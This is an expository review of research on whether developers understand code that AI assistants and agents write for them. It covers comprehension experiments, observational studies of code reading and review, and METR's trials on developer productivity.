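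The evidence is stronger for some links than for others. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) presents a series of randomised trials that support the link from AI help to weaker work without it. But Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, point out that existing studies find short-term effects on particular tasks, and do not establish a decline that persists after people stop using AI. For a full cycle, weaker skill must also lead people to rely on AI more, and Tavantzis and colleagues say nobody has yet investigated this.

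### The case for leaving code unread

Programmers have given up an important kind of understanding before, and few of them miss it. Early programmers wrote instructions for one particular machine. After compilers became reliable, most programmers stopped reading machine code, and many developers today have never looked at their own programs' machine code. They lost a skill but gained the ability to write much larger programs. Someone who makes this comparison can accept everything Bainbridge says about fading skills and still argue that a skill matters only while people need it.

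Not understanding his harness also adds little to what Peter already doesn't know. He hasn't read the operating system, the database or the Python interpreter, and even in the 1980s no single developer understood the whole of a large system. Storey reports that some people think understanding the code is often unnecessary, much as managers have always had to trust their teams.

Reading code also does not guarantee understanding it. Naur's own evidence supports the opposing side here, because group B had the code and the documents and still missed the design. Osmani (2026) criticizes unread code in *Comprehension Debt* but accepts that engineers have approved changes they did not fully understand. The realistic alternative to leaving the harness unread is therefore often a tired engineer skimming it.

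For finding unexpected behaviour, having an agent run the software could easily be a better use of Peter's time than reading the harness. He may think of a few dozen awkward conversations if he reads carefully, but an agent can invent thousands and run them overnight, with cities that share names, customers who change their minds halfway through, and cards that expire before payment. It can then trace each failure to a line of code.

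Simon Willison (2026), a developer who blogs about programming with AI, has prompted "entire new features into existence without reviewing their implementations" and says this "works surprisingly well". He thinks losing track of how code works often doesn't matter. If the code only fetches some data and outputs it in a standard format, he writes, the details are "likely simple enough that we don't need to care". He would try the feature, guess how it works and glance over the code to be sure.

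Willison's defence has limits. He found himself "getting lost in my own projects", and each new feature became harder to reason about, until he could no longer decide confidently what to do next. He says that when the core of an application becomes a black box, it slows later work as technical debt does. Another practitioner, in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues, gives a different reason not to worry, saying that developers "don't need to trust the LLM's output" if they can check it against a specification.

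### How far the compiler comparison holds

The comparison with compilers depends on the programming language's specification, which defines what each program means, apart from a few cases it leaves open. Two good compilers may turn the same program into quite different machine code, but running either version should give the same results. A developer can ignore the machine code because everything they care about is in the source.

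A request in plain language leaves much more undecided. If Peter asks for an assistant that "cancels unpaid bookings after a while", the coding agent has to choose how long to wait, whether to warn the customer, and what to do if a payment arrives a second too late. Osmani argues that no specification captures all such decisions, and that two engineers working from the same one would build systems that behave differently without either being wrong. He says a specification detailed enough to prevent this would be more or less the program itself. Tests also miss things, such as his example of an item on a screen that turns completely transparent when the user drags it, which nobody would think to test for.

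A developer using a compiler keeps the source, edits it and compiles it again, whereas one using a coding agent usually keeps the generated code and builds the next change on top of it. The original request may remain only in an old chat, and running it again would probably produce a different program. The agent's unstated choices stay in the code, and the next agent cannot tell which of them Peter wanted.

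Track records differ too. Millions of people may use the same version of a compiler, so somebody will probably run into a bug before Peter does, but nobody else runs his harness. A coding agent's good record on other people's programs is a reason to expect that the harness works, but it is weaker evidence than a long record for the harness itself.

An AI agent may be more like a colleague than a compiler, since people also interpret vague requests and fill in the gaps. But a colleague who built the harness would remember some of the reasons for its design a month later, while an agent keeps nothing from a finished session unless someone saves it. An agent can reread the whole harness in minutes, whereas a new employee might need weeks. Rereading lets it work out again what the code does, but not always why the code was written that way.

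The argument for leaving code unread is strong when the builder can fully state the required behaviour and check it. Peter probably has no reason to read a program that converts dates between two formats, for example. The argument is weak when the agent has made choices that affect customers, because somebody has to decide whether those choices are right. To find them, Peter could ask the agent for a list instead of reading every line.

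### When skipping comprehension pays

Even where understanding would be useful, it may not be worth its price. The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that Peter can either learn how a new component works now or skip this and learn it later if he has to. Skipping pays if

hours saved now > (chance of a later change × hours to relearn) + (chance of failure × extra hours to diagnose)

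Suppose a builder would save 6 hours now by not learning how a component works. There is a 50% chance that he will need to change the component, which would then take 8 hours to learn, and a 10% chance that it will fail and take 30 extra hours to diagnose. The expected time lost later is 0.5 × 8 + 0.1 × 30 = 7 hours, so he should learn it now. If the chance of a change is only 20%, the expected loss falls to 4.6 hours and skipping the learning saves time. The break-even point is a 37.5% chance of a change.

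Other assumptions can matter just as much:

| Assumptions | Expected cost of skipping | Does it pay to save 6 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of a change | 7 hours | No |
| 20% chance of a change | 4.6 hours | Yes |
| 50% chance, but an agent's explanations cut relearning to 3 hours | 4.5 hours | Yes |
| 50% chance, but half the benefit of learning now would fade before he needs it | 3.5 hours | Yes |
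| 20% chance, and learning now would also prevent half of the failures, each of which does harm worth 200 hours | 14.6 hours | No |

Understanding can fade. In Tech Lead Journal's *From Technical Debt to Triple Debt*, Storey recalls returning after three months to code she had written herself, long before AI tools, and not remembering how it worked. Peter may likewise forget what he works to understand today before he needs it. The last row, however, strengthens the case for understanding the code now, because it adds the harm that a failure does to customers. This is consistent with advice from one practitioner, cited by Tavantzis and colleagues, to keep especially strong human ownership of authentication, payments, data deletion and database migrations.

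The model treats each decision separately, so it misses the cycle that Huang and Vishnoi describe. Suppose Peter goes a year without learning components in advance, and his skills weaken. Relearning a component now takes him 12 hours, and diagnosing a failure takes 40 extra hours. With a 20% chance of a change, skipping now takes an average of 6.4 hours per component, up from 4.6. But learning a component in advance now takes 8 hours instead of 6, so skipping still looks like the right choice every time, even though each component takes him longer than it did a year ago.

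## Experiments that test whether developers understand code AI wrote for them

People may understand a program less well when AI writes it, as much of the worry about unread code assumes. But someone who doesn't have to type out a function has more time to read it, and can ask the AI about anything that looks odd. Between November 2025 and November 2026, researchers published at least six experiments on the question. In each, they gave people programming tasks, varied how much help they had from AI, and then tested what they understood. Depending on the experiment, the test covered a new library, a program that people had just made, or a larger existing program.

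### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 developers who wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, such as writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution on request.

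Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind Trio, reading code that uses it, and finding bugs in that code. The developers who had the assistant averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. This is a fairly large gap, about three-quarters of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). Shen and Tamkin also report the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. People without the assistant scored higher on average at every level of programming experience.

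The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time either. All 26 people who had it finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 without it ran out of time, but some people spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions to it.

The gap was widest on debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the assistant ran into more errors, a median of three against one for people with it. Some errors, such as starting an operation and never waiting for its result, came from misunderstanding Trio, and people had to learn something about the library to fix them. This fits Bainbridge's account of how operators learn. But the experiment did not vary the number of errors independently of access to the assistant, so we can't tell how much of the gap the errors explain.

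### Understanding one's own program

In *More Code, Less Understanding?* (2026), Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues asked 69 people, including 14 professional developers, to do one programming task with any AI tools they liked and another without AI. The tasks included writing a program to manage a gift list and adding features to the game Snake, and participants had up to 75 minutes per task. OpenAI's o1 model then generated questions about the code each person had just produced, such as where the code performed a certain step or why they had chosen a particular approach. The researchers threw out questions that were trivial or made no sense.

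People completed far more of the task with AI, with a median completeness score of 84 out of 100, compared with 35 without it. The median share of questions they answered correctly was 87.5% with AI and 100% without it. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the researchers estimated the drop in correct answers at about 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1 to 11.

That is a small loss, and the AI users were generally answering questions about more code, in programs that did more than twice as much. But people could look at their code while they answered, so the test measures how well they could navigate it more than what they remembered. After using AI, they switched between files, usually the questions and their code, an average of 87 times, compared with 34 without AI. The questions may also have been too easy to reveal the full gap, since so many people got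 everything right without AI.

The loss was much larger on the task where AI helped most. A dozen master's students had to write a set of tests for a program that manages movies. Those who used AI answered 55% of the questions correctly on average, and those who worked without it answered 93%. The two groups were very small and made up of different people, so the exact figures aren't reliable.

Martin-Lopez and colleagues let people choose their tools and kept no detailed record of how they used them. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues looked specifically at coding agents in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026). They had 54 computer science students build a web version of tic-tac-toe with a 5-by-5 board and two symbols per turn. One group used an agent that edited their files directly. The other used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so its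 users had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

The researchers preferred a limited chatbot to a complete ban on AI because bans are hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

After building the game, the students answered 12 questions about their own code, of which they could see only short snippets included in the questions. Half tested recall, such as which functions the program contained. The rest asked what a snippet was for, or how changing it would affect the game.

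The agent users had finished the game faster and more accurately, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on these questions. The gap appeared in three of the four types of question, but not in questions about the effect of a change, which come closest to testing whether someone can predict what a program will do. The experiment therefore suggests that agent users knew less about what was in their program and what it was for, but it gives weaker evidence that they were worse at predicting its behaviour.

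All the students then had 20 minutes, with the limited chatbot, to add three features: a win for taking all four corners, coloured symbols and a reset button. The agent users did slightly better, though they should have done worse if weaker comprehension makes code harder to change.

Agent users probably had the advantage because they started with better code, since it is easier to add a reset button to a game that works. To check this, Balepur and colleagues used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how the two groups would compare if their first versions had been equally accurate. By that estimate, agent users did worse.

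An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 90% of agent users start with a working game and average 70 points on the extension, while the rest average 40. Suppose also that 40% of chatbot users start with a working game and average 80, while the rest average 50. Among people who start with a working game, chatbot users average 10 points more than agent users, and the same is true among people who don't. Yet agent users average 67 overall and chatbot users only 62, because a much larger share of agent users start with a working game.

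The reversal is weaker evidence than the quiz. Someone who built a working game out of five-line snippets is probably a better programmer than someone who got one from an agent, and might have done better on the extension for that reason alone. The regression adjusts for students' scores on an earlier quiz, but 12 multiple-choice questions can't fully measure skill. A builder who just wants the new features to work may also care more about the simple comparison, in which the agent users did slightly better.

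Among chatbot users, students who showed more background knowledge on the first quiz built more accurate games. Nearly all agent users built accurate games, but those with more background knowledge understood theirs better. A teacher or manager couldn't have told from the finished games alone which agent users understood them.

### Finding errors in familiar and unfamiliar code

In both of these experiments, participants had played some part in making all the code. Oertel and colleagues added a comparison with code that participants had no part in making. They tested 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each person wrote one short Java method by hand and another with help from a chat model, and read only the description of a third. The three methods removed a line break from the end of a text, turned percentages into grades, and calculated invoices.

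Once people's code had passed a set of tests, the researchers planted errors in it, for example by changing a plus to a minus. They also planted errors in a ready-made solution to the third problem. Then they asked people to find the errors without AI or any other tools. They hadn't mentioned this part in advance, because people might have studied their code unusually carefully if they had known.

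| | Written by hand | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated seconds per error found | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Share of marked errors that weren't errors | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Average time to write the code | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |

The seconds per error are estimates adjusted for programming skill and other differences, and they limit the influence of a few very slow people. The plain averages, in the same order, are 37.1, 60.4 and 108.5 seconds. In one sentence, the paper reverses the comparison, with people taking 268% longer to find an error in their own code than in unseen code. The figures show that an error in unseen code took 2.68 times as long to find, or 168% longer.

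With AI, people wrote the code about ten minutes faster and then spent 30 seconds longer looking for errors in it. They also missed roughly one more error for every three programs. On these averages, each extra missed error would have to cause nearly half an hour of work later to cancel out the time saved. That could easily happen in a payment system, but it is less likely in a prototype. This is only a rough guide, because each program in the experiment was a single method with four planted errors, and real programs are much longer and don't usually have errors planted in them.

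### Why AI-assisted code falls in between

The people who used the chat model had done quite a lot of work on the code. They had decided what to ask for, judged the answer, fitted it into a project and got it through the tests. This work was often necessary because of the model, Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched off. In the researchers' own trials, it failed the grading task on all ten first attempts when given only the task description. Five people said the mistakes they made while programming later helped them guess where the planted errors might be.

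Compared with people who had written the code by hand, people who had used AI mostly lacked memory of it. For each error a person found, the researchers asked whether they had noticed it because they remembered the original code. People said yes for 59% of the errors they found in handwritten code and 34% of those they found in AI-assisted code. Given the overall success rates, out of every 100 errors planted in handwritten code, people found roughly 52 by remembering and 36 in other ways. In AI-assisted code, they found about 27 by remembering and 53 in other ways. If people reported this accurately, the whole advantage of handwritten code came from memory.

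If the main benefit of writing code by hand is remembering what it looked like, much of that benefit may fade as quickly as Storey's memory of her own code did. People might remember the reasons for a design longer than its exact text, but a search for planted errors doesn't test whether they do.

With unseen code, people had only the description to work from. About one in eight of the errors they reported weren't errors, which suggests that they sometimes mistook an unfamiliar approach for a mistake. Eight people, mostly less experienced, said AI-assisted code was also harder to understand because it wasn't what they would have written, or because it used functions they didn't know. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, a study of 32 beginners, also lists unfamiliar Python syntax among the reasons they struggled to understand AI-generated functions. The beginners succeeded on only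 32.5% of the tasks.

### Working in an existing codebase

Developers usually add to existing programs. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, gave graduate students a 3,818-line web application for sports data. The students spent up to 30 minutes adding a feature without AI, then answered questions about the application. They repeated this with a different feature, using GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside the code editor. Summaries of the study give different sample sizes, but the current version of the paper analyses 15 people.

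Copilot cut the average time for the first part of the task from 21 minutes to 11, and raised the average number of tests that the students' code passed from 4.2 to 7.2 out of 13. Their comprehension scores were 52% without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with only 15 people, the results are also compatible with a true loss of ten percentage points or a small gain.

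All participants used Copilot second, after half an hour with the same application. Familiarity should have raised their scores the second time, but the scores didn't improve, so using Copilot may have cancelled out that gain. Participants may also have been tired by then, which would have lowered their scores.

Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, asked 21 students to add customer registration to an online shop with about 250 files, using either ChatGPT or ordinary web searches. The students then had to add a login feature, which needed similar changes, without outside help. After each task, they sketched how the parts of the system fitted together and answered multiple-choice questions.

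Students with ChatGPT scored an average of 59% on comprehension, compared with 62% for those without it. Six of the 11 students with ChatGPT completed the registration task, as did four of the ten without it. Only three students completed the login task, one with ChatGPT and two without, which is too few to compare the groups.

Oertel and colleagues later described this result as no major difference in comprehension. Qiao and colleagues cite it, along with Balepur's experiment, which found a large loss, as evidence that faster work doesn't bring better understanding. Both descriptions are accurate, but this result doesn't show that AI reduced comprehension.

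The losses may be smaller in an existing codebase because neither group had written most of the code that the questions covered. People also learned only part of an unfamiliar program in the time they had, with or without AI, so there was less understanding to lose. None of the experiments tested these explanations, and small samples could have produced the same pattern.

### Asking for concepts and delegating the work

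The averages don't show the large differences between people who used the same tool. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the developers who had the assistant and sorted 24 of them by how they used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
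| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people who asked for concepts or explanations averaged about 69%, slightly above the 67% of the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. Having AI write the code doesn't seem to be enough to explain a low score, since the two people who generated code and then asked about it did best. Retyping the assistant's code by hand didn't seem to help, since people who did so scored about the same as people who pasted it.

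The four people who kept asking for fixes had the lowest scores and the slowest times. They may have asked for help because they were struggling with Trio from the start.

The other experiments found similar patterns. Balepur and colleagues linked lower comprehension to copying and pasting into prompts and to accepting the agent's edits automatically. Oertel and colleagues found that people took longer to find errors when more of their final code came from the model and when they copied more of the task description into their prompts. People who rated themselves as more skilled with language models also took longer to find them.

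Qiao and colleagues split their students into those who scored higher and lower on comprehension after using Copilot. On average, the higher scorers looked back 10.8 times at code they had just written, against 2.3 times for the lower scorers. The lower scorers spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's responses, against 8% for the higher scorers. They may have had little to learn from these responses, because several students said that Copilot tended to supply code without explaining how it fitted into the rest of the program. The result therefore may not conflict with the benefit of asking for explanations.

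Alakmeh and colleagues sorted their students into three types. Three "self-sufficient" students could understand, plan and carry out a change alone, and their comprehension scores averaged 73%. Ten "understanding-gated" students, who averaged 76%, understood the system and made their own plans but often needed AI to carry them out. Eight "AI-steered" students depended on AI for most of the work and averaged 36%.

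These figures partly reflect how the researchers classified the students. Sketches and comprehension answers helped determine each student's type, so a student who understood little was more likely to count as AI-steered. Three of the eight AI-steered students also had no access to AI in the experiment, so AI use during the task can't explain their scores.

More surprisingly, none of the ten understanding-gated students finished the login task, although they understood the system as well as the three self-sufficient students, who all finished both tasks. Many of the ten got stuck on details of the programming tools. Evidently, people can know how a system fits together and still be unable to change it without help, and AI may be particularly useful to them.

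None of the researchers assigned people to a way of using AI, so participants who asked about concepts may have scored well because they were already more curious or better at programming. A proper test would randomly assign people to different ways of working, for instance by requiring some to explain generated code before using it.

### What people think they understand

These experiments suggest that most people notice at least part of what they don't understand about the code. This matters because developers who wrongly believe they understand code have no reason to set aside time to read it.

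In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people with the assistant reported learning less than those without it. Several wrote afterwards that they wished they had paid more attention, and one mentioned "a lot of gaps" in their understanding. Ten of Qiao's 15 students said Copilot hadn't helped them understand the application, which was consistent with their scores. In Alakmeh's experiment, the AI-steered students rated their confidence in making another similar change at 1.9 out of 5, compared with 4.7 for the self-sufficient students.

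In a study by Oertel and colleagues, 33 people rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood each of the two programs they had made, before searching for errors. Twelve rated their handwritten code higher, three rated their AI-assisted code higher, and 18 rated both the same. But on average, people found errors faster and more often in handwritten code.

The ratings were still informative, since each extra point on the scale went with about 20% less time per error. The scale may have been too coarse to show small differences, since 24 people gave their handwritten code the top mark. In the interviews afterwards, everyone agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than code they write. But by then they knew what the test was about, so some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

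People can be wrong about why some code is hard to understand. One person found the unseen program easier than their own AI-assisted one and thought this was because human-written code is easier to follow, but a model had written the unseen program too.

People who notice a gap in their understanding don't always act on it. Oertel's team thought participants might spend some of the time they saved on more careful testing, but the screen recordings showed no obvious difference. Of the 35 participants, 27 ran the tests on their AI-assisted code and 25 on their handwritten code. Ten admitted to checking the generated code only superficially. One of them said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

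Balepur's students also reported understanding their code less well with the agent, but they still preferred it because it was quick and easy to use. That preference may have been sensible, since they had a game to finish, didn't know anyone would ask about the code, and had no reason to think they would need it again.

### How far the results reach

It would be a mistake to average the six results, because the tests and the kinds of help were so different.

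| Experiment | What people had to understand | Help compared | With more AI | With less or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | A new library | Chat or no AI | 50% | 67% |
| Balepur and colleagues | Their own game, mostly from memory | Agent or limited chatbot | More than 0.8 standard deviations lower | – |
| Oertel and colleagues | Their own short methods | Chat or no AI | 80% of errors | 88.5% of errors |
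| Martin-Lopez and colleagues | Their own programs, with the code in view | Any AI tools or none | 87.5% (median) | 100% (median) |
| Qiao and colleagues | An existing application | Copilot or no AI | 48% | 52% |
| Alakmeh and colleagues | An existing application | Chat or no AI | 59% | 62% |

All six differences are in the same direction, although the last two are too small to distinguish from chance. The two largest losses came from tests of what people had learned or could remember. The loss was smaller when people could look at their code, as they usually can at work. This is more reassuring for a developer fixing a bug at their desk than for one deciding in a meeting whether a new feature is feasible.

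Only one of the experiments compared an agent with a more limited tool, so there is little direct evidence about working with agents, as many developers now do. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than chat does, because people have even less to do. The large gap in Balepur's experiment is consistent with this but doesn't test it, because the comparison group also had some help from AI.

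The programs were also small. People spent at most a couple of hours on each task and wrote anything from a single method to a simple game or web feature. By comparison, Peter's harness is a few thousand lines long. Three of Oertel's participants saw little or no difference on tasks as small as the experiment's, but expected one to appear as programs grew. On the other hand, developers at work have better reasons and more time to learn a system than volunteers do. At least 137 of the 246 people in the six experiments were students. Shen and Tamkin's participants were mostly professional or freelance developers, but they had no reason to care about Trio after the session.

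These experiments used models that are now well out of date. Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, as did Alakmeh's team, Balepur's team used GPT-4.1, and Oertel's team used a fairly small model that they could run on their own computers. A better model would leave people fewer mistakes to find and fix, and so less of the practice that seemed to help them learn. It might also write code closer to what they expect, which Oertel's team suggests could make the code easier to understand. We don't know which effect is larger.

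Most of the tests also removed or restricted AI when people had to show what they understood. This is the only way to find out what people know without help, but most of them would normally use AI to handle a bug. A developer who can't find an error alone might find it in a minute with an agent. The results are therefore most relevant where someone has to work without AI or judge whether its answer is right. Alakmeh and colleagues add that a poor result without AI is hard to interpret, since it could come from a lack of skill or the sudden loss of a tool the person uses every day.

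All six experiments tested people in the same session as the programming, so they can't test the slower decline in skill described by Bainbridge and by Huang and Vishnoi. They also can't show whether the person who wrote a program by hand still understands it better when it needs changing. To find out, researchers would have to bring the same people back some months later and ask them to change their code.

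## Observation of what developers read and review when agents write the code

A developer who never opens the code an agent wrote can't learn much about how it works. Quizzes don't measure how often this happens, so other researchers have watched people work with agents or studied project records on GitHub.

### Reading the code or running the app

Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *The Vibe Paradox*, observed 11 students with development experience in two 20-minute programming sessions each. In one session, the student used GitHub Copilot Chat, which answered questions and proposed changes for the student to apply. In the other, they used the agent in the code editor Cursor, which edited the files itself. Students worked on their own project in one session and on a speedgolf web application they had never seen in the other. Five used the agent on their own project and chat on the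 speedgolf application, and six did the opposite.

The researchers split each session into cycles, running from one prompt to the next, and noted what the student looked at in between.

| | Chat, unfamiliar code | Chat, own project | Agent, unfamiliar code | Agent, own project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles in which students read code | 62% | 73% | 34% | 29% |
| Prompts directed at the code | 49% | 64% | 11% | 7% |
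| Mental load, as a multiple of the resting level | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Students with usable brain recordings | 5 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Students looked at the running app in 83% of cycles with the agent, compared with 47% with chat. In their most common cycle with the agent, they went straight from the prompt to the app, skipping the code and the agent's description of its changes. With chat, they asked questions such as "what are the paths to these files?", while a typical request to the agent was "Make the shadow a little bigger".

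The drop in code reading is too consistent to be due to chance, even with 11 people. But students using chat had to open files to apply its suggestions, and the researchers counted moving through files as reading code. Some of the drop may therefore come from students no longer editing by hand rather than from less careful checking. Looking at the app is also a good way to check visual details such as the size of a shadow, though it's a poor way to find out what happens when a payment arrives a second too late.

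### What the brain recordings can show

The students also wore an EEG headset, which records electrical activity at the scalp. Schutz and colleagues used it to estimate mental load and investment in the work. They measured load by dividing the strength of theta waves at the front of the head by the strength of faster alpha waves further back. This ratio tends to rise when people hold more in working memory. They measured investment by subtracting the logarithm of alpha strength at the left front of the head from the logarithm at the right front. Positive values suggest that a person is drawn to an activity, and negative values suggest that they are pulling away from it.

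Measured load was higher with the agent than with chat on both kinds of project, especially while students wrote prompts and looked at the app. Investment stayed near zero with the agent, at −0.04 on students' own projects and 0.17 on the unfamiliar code. With chat, it was 0.38 on their own projects and swung between strongly positive and strongly negative on the unfamiliar code. The researchers conclude that handing the work to the agent left students indifferent to the outcome, even on software they had built themselves.

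The recordings are too limited to support that conclusion. Each student used the agent on only one kind of project, so the comparison on students' own projects is between three people with the agent and six other people with chat. The study has 7,924 two-second samples, but hundreds from one person mostly add information about that person, so one unusual student out of three could shift the result. People also differ in the resting balance of EEG activity between the two sides of the head, and the researchers didn't subtract a resting value from their measure of investment. They describe the EEG results without testing them statistically because one combination had so few people.

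The EEG signals would be hard to interpret even with a larger sample. A value near zero could come from indifference or calm concentration, and high load could come from confusion or careful checking. EEG's advantage is that it records people continuously, without interrupting them or relying on their own account. The EEG results here are a reason to run a bigger study, while the screen recordings are already fairly good evidence of how these students checked their work.

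At the end, students rated their trust in AI. The six who had used the agent on unfamiliar code gave higher ratings than the other five, although they didn't do significantly better on the tasks. Everyone had used both tools by then, so we can't tell which tool, if either, raised their trust.

### Four engineers and a spreadsheet

Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four engineers at a large software company in the Philippines use an agent called Cline. The engineers' experience ranged from less than a year to more than ten years. The task was to write a script that searches a folder of Excel files for one with a "dashboard" sheet and copies some of its columns into a new workbook.

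All four engineers paid close attention at the start, and three read the agent's plan carefully. Their attention dropped once the agent began writing and running code. Two looked around the room while it worked, and the most experienced made the remark that became the paper's title. They stopped when the workbook looked right. Only the engineer who noticed something wrong in the output went back and gave the agent clearer instructions until the result was correct.

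In a survey immediately afterwards, which participants answered without access to the code, none could say how many functions the script had, and two could explain what its first function did.

Counting functions is a harsh test, since people who write a script by hand may not remember the number either. A script that someone will run only once may also need no checking beyond a look at the workbook. With four people and no comparison group, the study can't show how common this behaviour is. It's more useful for describing when attention fades. These engineers thought hard about what they wanted and looked at the output, but paid little attention to the code in between.

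### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed whole projects over months. The study matched 806 GitHub projects that had added a settings file for Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't. It compared how the two groups changed over time, so that trends affecting all projects would cancel out.

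In the first month, adopters added roughly three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. The lasting changes were a 30% rise in warnings from static analysis tools, which scan code for likely problems without running it, and a 42% rise in code complexity.

Larger programs tend to have more warnings and more complexity. When He and colleagues allowed for program size in a separate analysis, they found no significant effect on warnings and about 9% more complexity. A settings file shows only that somebody tried Cursor, so some of the early speed may also have faded because people stopped using it. These were also early tools, and Cursor didn't make its agent the default until February 2025.

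Neither number measures comprehension, because comprehension depends on the people as well as the code. A team that has worked on a complicated program for years can understand it far better than a tidy one that an agent wrote this morning. If Storey's predictions are right, both numbers could improve as comprehension gets worse.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 37,623 pull requests from five coding agents with matched pull requests from people. The agents' code had 37% lower odds of containing a security smell, a pattern that often signals a vulnerability, largely because agents less often wrote passwords and keys directly into the code. This result is good for whoever runs the code, but it doesn't show whether anyone read it.

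### Who reviews an agent's changes

Code review can be observed more directly, since GitHub records who commented on a pull request and who approved it. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents and found that 61% received no review. The high rate seems to be mostly due to which projects use agents. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' and 35% of the people's went without review.

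Many of these reviews came only from AI tools. By the paper's counts, a person took part in reviewing 30% of agents' pull requests in the shared projects and 31% of people's. But about a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% of those on people's. People wrote about 43 comments per 100 agent pull requests and 74 per 100 human ones, excluding these instructions and other commands to automated tools but including remarks as short as "thanks".

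Human review of agents' work has since become more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in mid-2025, more than half of merged (accepted) agent pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen close to 14%, the usual level for pull requests written by people.

The developer who asks an agent for a change is often the only person who reviews it. This was true of 40% of agents' pull requests, while 21.5% of people's pull requests had no review from anyone but their author. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if the developer who requested it counts as an independent reviewer, and less if that developer counts as the author. For comprehension, one careful reader is much better than none. But developers are less likely than a colleague to notice a mistake in their own request, and if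 they leave, the project loses the only person who has read the change.

Reviews can also become lighter over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests over seven months in 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30% in the earlier half of their reviews to 37% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth to 0.79 in the latest tenth. The approval rate for pull requests written by people in the same projects didn't rise.

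Growing complacency among reviewers could explain this, and Bainbridge's account of monitoring suggests it might occur. But agents also improved during 2025, and better code deserves more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues didn't directly measure the code's quality, so they can't rule out better code as the explanation.

Agarwal and colleagues say their trend is the opposite of this one. Both could be right, because one study measures whether anyone reviewed a change and the other measures how reviewers responded. Yu's data also end in July 2025, around when the share of unreviewed changes began to fall.

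Counts of comments and revisions are hard to interpret for other reasons. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that conversations have 11.8% more exchanges when people review AI-written code, but two-thirds of these conversations continue with an AI agent taking part. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), a manual inspection of 364 merged agent pull requests found no sign in 79% of them that a reviewer had requested or made changes. By contrast, *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites an earlier finding that nearly half of merged changes by Anthropic's Claude Code needed human revision.

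The choice of agent may explain much of this disagreement. In the manual inspection, reviewers had requested or made changes in 29 of 49 pull requests from Copilot, but in only 1 of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. Developers may also correct an agent's work before they open a pull request, and those corrections do not appear in the review.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

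### How fast developers think they are

Developers' own accounts of how carefully they work may be unreliable, since they can be wrong even about how long their work takes. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own projects. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (with a plausible range of 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

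METR (2026) has since tried to update this result with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten people from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR also considers them unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Others refused to take part for the same reason. Some ran several agents at once, which made it hard to record how long each task took.

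METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools, but it's good evidence that people can misjudge their own work. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR has tentative reasons to doubt the size of such self-reported gains, and its own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work.

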